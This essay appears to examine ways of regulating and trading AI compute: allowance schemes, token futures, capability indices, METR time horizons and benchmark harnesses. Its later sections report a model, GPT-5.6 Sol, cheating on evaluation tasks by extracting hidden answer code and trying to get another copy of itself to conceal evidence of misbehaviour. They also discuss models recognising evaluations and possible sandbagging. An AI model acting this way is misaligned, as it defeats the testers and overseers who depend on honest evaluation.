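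Free allocation can entrench the companies that already use the most compute. In the two-firm example, each firm's 70 free allowances are worth $63 million at the market price. A newcomer that needed ten allowances would have to pay at least $9 million, possibly to its competitors.

Bornstein and Bedi reject giving every firm an equal share of allowances, because that would force a company such as OpenAI to turn away users. They expect small, efficient firms to gain by selling spare allowances. But their formula gives a small firm few allowances. A firm that needs 20% less power than the benchmark could sell a fifth of its allocation, which would bring in little if it ran few models.

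The regulator could auction the allowances instead, so that established companies pay as well. The sulphur programme held back nearly 3% of its allowances for a yearly auction, partly to guarantee newcomers a supply. A rich company could still buy more allowances than it needed in order to keep rivals out, so the regulator might also have to limit how many one company can hold. Auctions also give companies more reason to move abroad, which is why carbon markets give so many allowances away.

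### Fixing the quantity or the price

A regulator could also tax compute and let companies decide how much to use. If the regulator knew every company's costs, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) how to choose between them when the regulator doesn't know those costs.

Suppose both firms in the example find a new use for compute, so giving up any unit costs them $450,000 more than the regulator expected. Under the cap they still use 140 units, but the price of an allowance rises from $900,000 to $1.35 million. Under a fixed tax of $900,000 per unit, they cut 30 units instead of 60, so their use rises to 170.

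Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let c be the rate at which the cost of cutting one more unit rises as firms cut more, and h the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises as they use more. In Weitzman's simplest case, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − h) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the surprise in costs. A tax is better if c is larger than h, and a cap is better if h is larger.

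For electricity, a tax looks better than a cap, because each extra kilowatt-hour does about as much harm as the last. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. This would add less than four cents an hour to the cost of running an H100 at its rated 700 watts, or about 1.5% of an hourly rent of $2.50, so it would do little to reduce computing.

If the danger rises steeply once a run passes a certain size, h is large and a fixed limit is safer than a tax, since a tax would let anyone willing to pay go past that size. The case for a limit is stronger still if models that are more valuable than expected also tend to be more dangerous than expected. That seems likely, because both value and danger depend on what the model can do. If larger models proved unexpectedly powerful, developers would be more willing to pay the tax and would train more of them just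 as the danger increased.

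## The case for trading tokens

Caps and taxes on compute apply to whoever runs the chips, but most companies that use AI don't own or rent chips. They send text to a developer's model and pay by the token. Supporters of token futures argue that exchanges should offer contracts on what these customers buy. Households buy electricity rather than turbines, and electricity futures likewise follow the price of power.

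*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) makes the most detailed case for trading tokens. Companies that use a model care about the quality and speed of its answers, and hardly at all about which chip produced them. Electricity has had futures since the 1990s even though, like tokens, it can't be stored. Supply is also slow to respond to demand, since a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while a popular new application can raise demand tenfold within days. Token prices have mostly fallen since 2023, but Xing expects them to swing both ways after about 2027, when buyers would need a hedge.

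Token prices also reflect improvements in software, which GPU-hour prices don't. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and produces 5 million tokens an hour, the tokens cost $0.50 per million. Software that doubles the output halves that cost to $0.25, while the rent stays the same. If futures existed for both GPU-hours and tokens, a company that rents chips and sells tokens could fix its margin in advance by buying the first and selling the second, as a gas-fired power station does with gas and electricity futures.

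### The Standard Inference Token

Xing's unit, the Standard Inference Token (SIT), is one token produced by a model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), 67% on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics). The thresholds are meant to match OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as of January 2024.

| Term | Proposed contract |
|---|---|
| Size | 1 million SIT |
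| Smallest price move | $0.01 |
| Expiry dates | Next six months and four quarters |
| Settlement | Cash, against a Token Price Index |
| Initial deposit (margin) | 8–12% of the contract's value |
| Price limits | Ten-minute halt after a 15% move, halt until the next session after 25% |

The SIT contract is far too small. At $2 per million tokens, the starting level in Xing's simulation, one contract would be worth $2, while CME's fees for trading and settling one GPU contract come to $6.85. A company that used a trillion tokens a month would need a million SIT contracts. An exchange could easily fix this by making each contract several thousand times larger.

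The index is harder to get right. It averages providers' prices by sales volume, with no provider above 30% of the weight, and first adjusts each price for the model's capability:

adjusted price = listed price × (standard score ÷ model's score)

If the standard score were 60, a model that scored 90 and cost $3 would enter the index at $2. Xing doesn't explain how to combine the three test results into one score.

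### The simulated hedge

According to Xing, token futures would reduce the volatility of a company's costs by 62% to 78%. Nobody has traded a token future, so the result depends entirely on an assumed model of how prices move. In this model, the price tends to fall by about 30% a year, with random variation of 40% a year and about three sudden jumps, more often up than down. After each disturbance, it returns halfway to the trend in about three months. Xing simulated three years of prices 10,000 times. Xing calls the parameters calibrated but doesn't show how they were derived from token prices, and leaves tests on real prices to later research.

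The published results are also inconsistent. In the main scenario, hedging lowers the standard deviation of costs from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens, or 64%. For the other two scenarios, Xing reports reductions in variance of 91% and 78%, which correspond to reductions in standard deviation of 70% and 53%. The range for standard deviation should therefore be 53% to 70%.

The unhedged figure of $1.80 is also surprisingly large. For a process of this kind, the long-run variance of the logarithm of the price is

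(0.40² + 3 × (0.10² + 0.25²)) ÷ (2 × 2.5) ≈ 0.076

where 0.40 is the random variation, 3 the number of jumps a year, 0.10 and 0.25 the average and spread of their size, and 2.5 the speed of return. The standard deviation is then about 28%, or a little over $0.50 on a price near $2. Either the scenarios add a great deal of risk that the parameters leave out, or the simulation contains a mistake.

Other writers have repeated the range without these qualifications. *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets* (Herman, 2026) lists it as "Monte Carlo evidence", and *全球算力金融化加速，上海如何下好先手棋* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) cites it when arguing for compute futures in Shanghai.

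### Plans in Shanghai and Washington

The Shanghai Futures Exchange is in the early stages of designing a token future, according to unnamed sources in *China works on AI token futures market*, a May 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard. One source said the research was preliminary and partly a response to rivalry with the United States. Another said it was too early to give a launch date. It was unclear when the exchange would ask for approval, and neither the exchange nor the securities regulator responded to Reuters.

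Public documents since then have not mentioned tokens. *全球首个算力期货即将登场，AI行业定价权或面临洗牌* (张, 2026) reports that on June 2 Shanghai's government called for preparatory work on electricity and compute futures. On October 15 the exchange's chairman, Tian Xiangyang, presented its plans to 2030. The exchange's own account, in 财经网's *2026 上海衍生品市场论坛举办 聚焦 “十五五” 时期我国期货衍生品市场高质量发展* (2026), lists liquefied natural gas, corrugated paper and electricity, but not tokens or compute. Tian spoke of "electricity and other" products, so the exchange may still be working on the idea, but it has not announced a contract.

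The US CFTC names a stated volume of inference tokens, alongside rented chip time, as a possible underlying good for a futures contract. It also asks what quality or grade adjustments would make units from different producers interchangeable.

### Why a million tokens is not a fixed amount

Xing compares the token to the kilowatt-hour and acknowledges only in passing that models divide text differently. A tokeniser, the program that divides the text, has a fixed list of character sequences, usually ones that were common in a large sample of text. A word on the list becomes one token, and a rarer word is split into several. Lists differ between developers and sometimes between one developer's models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its new tokeniser reduced a sample sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33 and the English one from 27 to 24.

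If one developer charges 10% less per token than another but its tokeniser splits the same text into 20% more tokens, its customers pay 8% more. Chicago's merchants faced a similar problem with their two weights for a bushel of corn. Xing's index doesn't adjust for differences between tokenisers. An index could convert every price to a common sample of text, but the correct conversion would be different for English prose, Gujarati and computer code.

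Developers also charge different prices for input, output and cached input, which is text that the model has already processed and the provider has kept in storage. An AI agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are cached. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding tasks at the list prices of the model Kimi K3, here at its lowest setting for reasoning:

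| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

An output token therefore costs about five times as much as a new input token and fifty times as much as a cached one. The SIT covers only output tokens, which account for about half of this bill. Hedging with the SIT would protect the other half only if input prices moved with output prices.

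Because these price ratios differ between providers, a token count can't even rank two tasks by cost. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the order can reverse as the ratio changes. Suppose one task needs 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and another needs 20,000 and 15,000. If output costs five times as much as input, the first task costs as much as 125,000 input tokens and the second as much as 95,000. If output costs ten times as much, the totals are 150,000 and 170,000, so the second task costs more.

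Reasoning models add another difference because they write long intermediate steps before answering. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), these steps made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen-4B, with and without reasoning. Switching reasoning on raised the model's average token use from 1,943 to 8,728 and its accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1%. Both settings use the same tokeniser and parameters, yet a customer who switches reasoning on pays for 4.5 times as many tokens. A token future would not cover that increase, because it pays out only when the price per token changes.

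Reasoning tokens have also had their own price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that reasoning models at one point cost 83 times as much per token as other models. Within two quarters, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, they cost only 0.51 times as much. During those months, a futures contract on the average price of both kinds of token would have been a poor hedge for a buyer of either.

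### When the cheaper token costs more

What a customer pays for a finished task depends on three numbers:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that are correct

*OckBench* (2025) reports the last two for a small and a large model from the same family. This comparison doesn't include prices, so the prices below are assumed, with the large model's tokens costing ten times as much each.

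| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per million tokens | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.023 | $0.052 |
| Correct answers | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.108 | $0.078 |

The large model costs 28% less per correct answer. The small one uses about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so it is cheaper only if its tokens cost less than about a fourteenth as much. This comparison still understates the small model's cost, because someone has to find out which of its answers are wrong. On easier questions, the small model might give short, correct answers and cost much less per correct answer than the large one.

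### What has happened to prices

The price per token for a given level of ability has fallen steeply. According to Xing, output from a GPT-4-level model cost about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $1.50 two years later. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracks the lowest price per token at which a model could reach a given score on each of several benchmarks. That price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The comparison does not hold the number of tokens fixed, so these rates overstate the saving if newer models write more to reach the same score.

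*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring what customers pay. It also holds the benchmark score fixed, but measures the cost of running the whole benchmark, which depends on how many tokens the models use. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Longer answers may explain part of the gap between this rate and Epoch AI's median, but the two studies also cover different models and benchmarks.

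Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds no clear trend in the price per task since April 2025. Zhu multiplies each model's listed price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then holds quality constant with a hedonic regression, a method that estimates how much of a price is due to a product's measured features. The central estimate of the annual change is +0.31, but the interval runs from −0.61 to +1.45, so the price may have risen or fallen. The main problem is that two thirds of the observations combine an earlier month's price with a token count that Zhu measured only later. The study is weak evidence that prices per task have stopped falling, but it shows that nobody yet has the data to settle a futures contract on them.

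### Grading tokens by quality

Xing proposes grading tokens by quality, as oil traders grade crude by density and sulphur content. The SIT has a single grade with a minimum standard. A minimum set by a model from January 2024 admits most of the models on sale in 2026, including some that are far more capable. Chicago's first class for spring wheat was similarly broad.

The adjustment for capability is meant to correct for this, but it fails in the OckBench example. With accuracy as the score, it would divide the large model's price by 3.1 relative to the small one's. The large model would then appear more than three times as expensive ($0.64 against $0.20), although it costs less per correct answer, because the formula adjusts for accuracy but not for the 4.4-fold difference in tokens per attempt. The formula would also reward padding. A provider could make its model write twice as much for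 the same answers and cut the price per token by a third. The model would appear cheaper in the index, but customers would pay a third more.

An exchange could instead use a named model as the grade, as CME does with chips. If the model belongs to one developer, that developer alone sets the price on which the contract settles. A model with openly available parameters would work better, because many companies can run it and compete to sell its tokens. Those tokens would all come from the same parameters and tokeniser, though the exchange would still have to specify the precision and the reasoning setting. The contract would lose its users when they moved to a newer model, as a contract on the H100 will when its users move to a newer chip.

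The other remedy is to grade models by the tokens they need for each correct answer on a set of reference tasks. This would correct for both padding and differences between tokenisers, but the index publisher would have to run every model on those tasks and repeat the tests whenever a developer changed a model. The contract would also then track the price of a solved task, and it would be only as reliable as the test used to judge whether a task was solved.

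## The case for measuring what models can do

A regulator and a token exchange could use the same tests of which tasks a model can solve. A model's benefits and harms depend on what it can do, while chips, operations and tokens are only inputs. Supporters of capability measures therefore want laws and contracts to refer directly to a model's abilities.

The EU's compute threshold shows the problem with measuring inputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, trained with less than a tenth of the compute, falls below it. Yet Llama has no visible lead on Epoch AI's index of general capability, where it scores 129 to DeepSeek-V3's 133, with overlapping margins of error. A capability threshold would also keep its meaning when developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

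### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't compare models over many years. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT-1. On an easy test, two recent models would both score close to 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The formula is

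expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
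|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 162.5 | 80% | 97% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near 145 but barely distinguishes a model at 162.5 from one at 170. WeirdML is less sensitive but stays useful for longer.

In practice, capabilities have to be estimated from known scores. Suppose a new model scores 80% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone would imply an ECI of about 163, and the ARC-AGI score alone about 152. If the two are equally noisy, the best single estimate is about 154, because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability and so carry more information about it. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once and publishes a range of plausible values for each model.

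The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else against those two models. Ho and colleagues used an easy language test as their zero, and the same models scored 1.81 and about 2.65. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude's on the first scale and 46% higher on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

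| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Epoch AI later gave a score of 167 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the interval for Claude Fable 5 spans five and a half months of progress.

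Ho and colleagues use a single number for each model for simplicity, and acknowledge that it can't describe the model fully. Their formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on programming tasks. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better.

A regulator that relies on a general capability index can miss dangerous abilities that are narrow. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so a dangerous biology model could rank far below a general chatbot. The benchmarks behind the general index also include almost nothing on cybersecurity, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for the separate cyber index described in its *Domain-specific ECI*.

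### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, has a scale with a more tangible unit. It gives a model over 100 programming tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, from a few minutes to about a day. It then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the person needs and β is the slope. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7, the curve gives:

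| Time a person needs | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes, or run all night and fail. A lawyer drafting a threshold would also have to choose a success rate, since this model's horizon is four hours at 50% but one hour at 80%.

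GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3.6 hours in METR's January 2026 table (METR, 2026), though METR later corrected its method and lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

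The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers use a third kind of measure in their own safety rules. They describe a dangerous ability in words, decide whether each new model has it, and apply stricter safeguards to the models that do.

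OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, Critical, covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The description gives no number for "many" and no test for "well-defended". Benchmark scores help, but only until a model reaches the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the result can't show how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test.

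Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams worked on two research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

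thezvi agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Nothing in the quoted results says whether 30 working days would have been enough, or a feasibility score of 5. The blogger thinks that such decisions rest on "vibes" and are usually good ones all the same.

Another threshold is for AI that speeds up AI research, and thezvi thinks Anthropic misjudged whether its model had crossed it. METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. That estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, so it doesn't settle the question. Still, two informed readers could see the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. That may be tolerable when a company is deciding on its own precautions, but somebody would have to prove the answer in a court or on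 an exchange.

### One model, several scores

The results of numerical tests depend on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a good score depends on learning the rules in few moves. When Astra launched, ARC Prize reported results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

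| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best run on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A law that applied to models scoring above 90% on the benchmark would have covered Astra with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

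TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the Sol score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. In July, before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

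ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things and now publishes labelled scores from both. A buyer who wants to compare developers needs the Standard harness. A regulator worried about misuse has more reason to use the strongest harness, since a criminal would not limit a model to a neutral one. But an old model's score can then change whenever someone writes a better harness for it.

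Even with one harness, testers have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
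| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model might attempt ten 16-hour tasks, solve two honestly, cheat on five and fail the other three. With the slope of 0.7 used above, its horizon would be 4 hours if the tester counts the five cheating attempts as failures, 11 hours if the tester discards them and 37 hours if the tester counts them as successes.

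Epoch AI's index is most consistent with the lowest of METR's estimates. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol about 161 points, 11 more than GPT-5. At five points per doubling, that would put the time horizon at roughly 16 hours. A horizon of 270 hours would correspond to about 181 points, far above any published score. The conversion is rough and extrapolates beyond its data, but METR reached a similar judgement from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, concluding that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

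Counting every trick as a failure, as was done for the 11.3-hour figure, hides some of what a model can do. Breaking into a test's hidden files takes skill, and a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would want to know about it.

### Faulty and outgrown tests

Some benchmarks contain grading errors. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and automated tests check the repairs. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that made only correct repairs might therefore score as little as 84%. A model could score higher if its training data included the expected solutions, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

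Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The revised version's hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% for Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about six problems.

A benchmark can also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and by September OpenAI had reported 98% for Astra. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March, less than six months before Astra's results, the best model scored about 0.5%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually last one to three years before the leading models reach the top scores. METR rebuilt its task set in January 2026 and described the new set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February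 (METR 2026).

A contract or law tied to one benchmark could therefore be useless within a year. The ECI can outlast its benchmarks because models tested on both old and new ones make it possible to place the new ones on the same scale. But it needs a steady supply of harder tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%, and the best models exceed 90% on one benchmark after another.

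Existing scores also move when the data change. GPT-5 nano, a small model, has an ECI of 138.8 in one of Epoch AI's published tables and 141.1 in another. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, and has also replaced its original statistical method. A difference of 2.3 points is small for a researcher, but it could move a model across a legal threshold.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

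A test can be free of errors and still measure the wrong ability, in which case it lacks what researchers call construct validity. A high score on a medical exam, for example, is valid evidence of medical skill only if people who score well also treat patients well. *AI Measurement Science* argues that developers of AI benchmarks often neglect construct validity, and that average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model's abilities carry over to work outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models.

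Another problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently when they think nobody is examining them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

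So far the cheating has raised scores, but a legal threshold would give developers a reason to want lower ones. A company could test its model with a weak harness, or train the model to refuse the tasks in a known test. An inspector who saw a low score would then have to find out whether the model lacked the ability or had it but didn't show it in the test, a problem that doesn't arise when counting chips.

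### Test rules, secrecy and margins of error

Supporters of capability measures can reply that other fields have made inconsistent tests dependable. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware. In its closed division, every company must run the same model to the same accuracy, while an open division allows changes. Companies publish their code, and competitors review each other's results before publication. ARC Prize's two labelled harnesses resemble these two divisions.

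Rules of this kind would have prevented the mistaken comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. They would help a regulator less, because companies enter MLPerf hoping for high scores, while a regulated company might try to score low. Its competitors might expose the attempt.

Keeping test questions secret keeps their answers out of the training data, and new questions can replace those that have leaked or become too easy. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 both have unpublished problems. But a company that lost its licence over a secret test could not check the questions for mistakes, and the errors in FrontierMath suggest that its objection might be justified. The tester could publish retired questions so that critics could look for mistakes, but only after the licensing decision.

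Published margins of error are easier to adopt, but the regulator then has to decide how to use them. Suppose that a law applies to models above 160 on the ECI. Among the models in Epoch AI's table released by the end of July 2026, the number it would cover depends on the figure that has to exceed 160:

- The lower end of the interval: no models
- The central estimate: four models
- The upper end of the interval: seven models

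The first rule would require near-certainty that a model is above the threshold, which favours developers. The third would cover any model that might plausibly be above it. A legislature could reasonably choose the first rule for a ban and the third for a light duty such as reporting.

### Why scores do not add

Suppose two models each solve half the tasks in a test, and someone can recognise a correct answer. If both models solve the same half, together they solve 50%. If each solves what the other can't, they solve 100%. If their successes are independent, they solve 75%. The individual scores are the same in all three cases.

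ECI scores can't be added up either. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Two such models with independent successes would together reach 75%. A single model would need an ECI of about 159 to reach 75% on WeirdML and about 151 on ARC-AGI, both far below the 291 that comes from adding the two models' ECIs.

Even the differences between scores are open to dispute. Ten ECI points always count as the same step, but at five points per doubling, each such step quadruples the time horizon. If one step raises the horizon from one hour to four, the next raises it from four to sixteen, so the second step is four times as large when measured in hours. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and the time horizon are the same graph with different vertical axes, and that neither measures capability itself. It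 also suggests that flaws shared by the benchmarks may explain why progress appeared to speed up on both scales in 2024. If so, the agreement between the scales is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems.

A cap-and-trade scheme can't work with such a scale. A regulator could not set a national total of 1,000 capability points and divide it, because nobody could say whether one model scoring 160 used up as much of the total as two scoring 80. Trading points would make no sense either, because buying ten points from a competitor would not make the competitor's model any weaker unless the law forced the competitor to withdraw it.

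### Grades, triggers and ceilings

A score can still sort models despite most of these objections, because sorting requires only that a better model gets a higher score. It can therefore serve as a grade, as the minimum scores in Xing's token contract do. A general index would be a poor guide to one particular skill, so a buyer of programming work might prefer a grade based on programming tests.

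One advantage of using a capability score to trigger legal duties is that small errors near the threshold may do little harm. A developer whose model scores just above it might have to file a report that a competitor with a slightly weaker model avoids. But a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models. The top score is rising by 14 points a year, so the best model would cross a threshold set ten points above today's top score in less than nine months. Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most advanced models would have to keep raising the threshold, while those worried about a particular danger would leave it unchanged.

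A cap on capability scores is harder to enforce than a cap on operations, because nobody can measure a model's score before training starts. A developer could test the model at intervals during training and stop near the limit, but it would still have the parameters, and a better harness or a little more training might push the score over the limit. A regulator could use both measures, with planned compute determining which runs to watch and capability tests determining whether each run may continue and who may use the resulting model.

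## The case that compute is too varied to be a commodity

A regulator can cap chip-hours or operations even if no two chips perform alike, but a market needs buyers who will accept any unit sold under the same name. Kelly Littlepage, the founder of OneChronos, doubts that compute has such buyers. According to Chmiel, he told Axios that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity". OneChronos plans a marketplace built around the differences between orders, so the company would gain if others agreed with him. But engineers' measurements of the machines give the sceptics some independent support, and the objection applies even to the simplest unit, an hour on a chip of a named model.

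### Buying a cluster

A training run that takes 7 million H100 hours needs about 10,000 chips in one place for a month, on a network fast enough for them to combine their results every few seconds. The developer therefore can't buy the hours wherever they are cheapest. A hundred H100s would also supply 7 million hours, but only after eight years. Ten thousand chips scattered over fifty cities could supply them in a month, but with ordinary training methods the chips would sit idle most of the time because results would take too long to travel between them.

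Carl Anthony, a co-founder of Symmetric Research, told the AI publication Transformer that the value of a data centre lies in its whole "computing fabric", including memory, networking, cooling, location and software. Markets Media reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, likewise describes his product as a complete platform and not just a chip. Both have a commercial interest, because Anthony's firm is developing its own standard compute unit for lenders and NVIDIA sells networking equipment as well as chips.

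A cash-settled contract only has to pay out when clusters become more expensive, though, so it matters why their price changes. If chips are scarce, the rents of a single H100 and a 10,000-chip cluster should rise together. But Kenneth Patchett of the cloud company Lambda argues in SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026) that the real shortage is of data centres designed for large-scale AI. If he is right, a surplus of small, scattered groups of H100s could push down the hourly rent of a single H100 while large clusters became more expensive.

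### What differs between two rented H100s

The version of the chip is the easiest difference to check. The PCIe card has 24% less peak speed at 16 bits than the SXM version, about 40% less memory bandwidth, and a power limit of 350 watts instead of 700. When the hardware site Chips and Cheese tested a PCIe card, its clock speed occasionally dropped to just under 80% of the maximum, apparently because the card hit its power limit.

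Chips of the same version also differ, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform and some chips run hotter than others. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha et al., 2022) compared such chips within each of five computing centres. Performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, and the worst outliers were 1.5 times slower than the median chip. In one cluster, 18% of the chips were 6% to 7% slower than the fastest at multiplying matrices. These chips were older than the H100, but *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that variation is getting worse as transistors shrink, and that it most affects programs with a lot of arithmetic.

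Network performance was the main source of variation on the two systems that Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2025) studied in *Unmasking Performance Variability in GPU Codes on Supercomputers*, and it depended partly on how much of the machine a few heavy users were occupying. A renter who tests the chips on the first day still can't know what other users will be running weeks later. The number of slow chips in a job made no difference on either system, although slow chips should matter more in a large job, where the fast ones have to wait for them. If one chip in a hundred were a bad outlier, a server with eight chips would contain one about 8% of the time, and a group of 512 almost always would.

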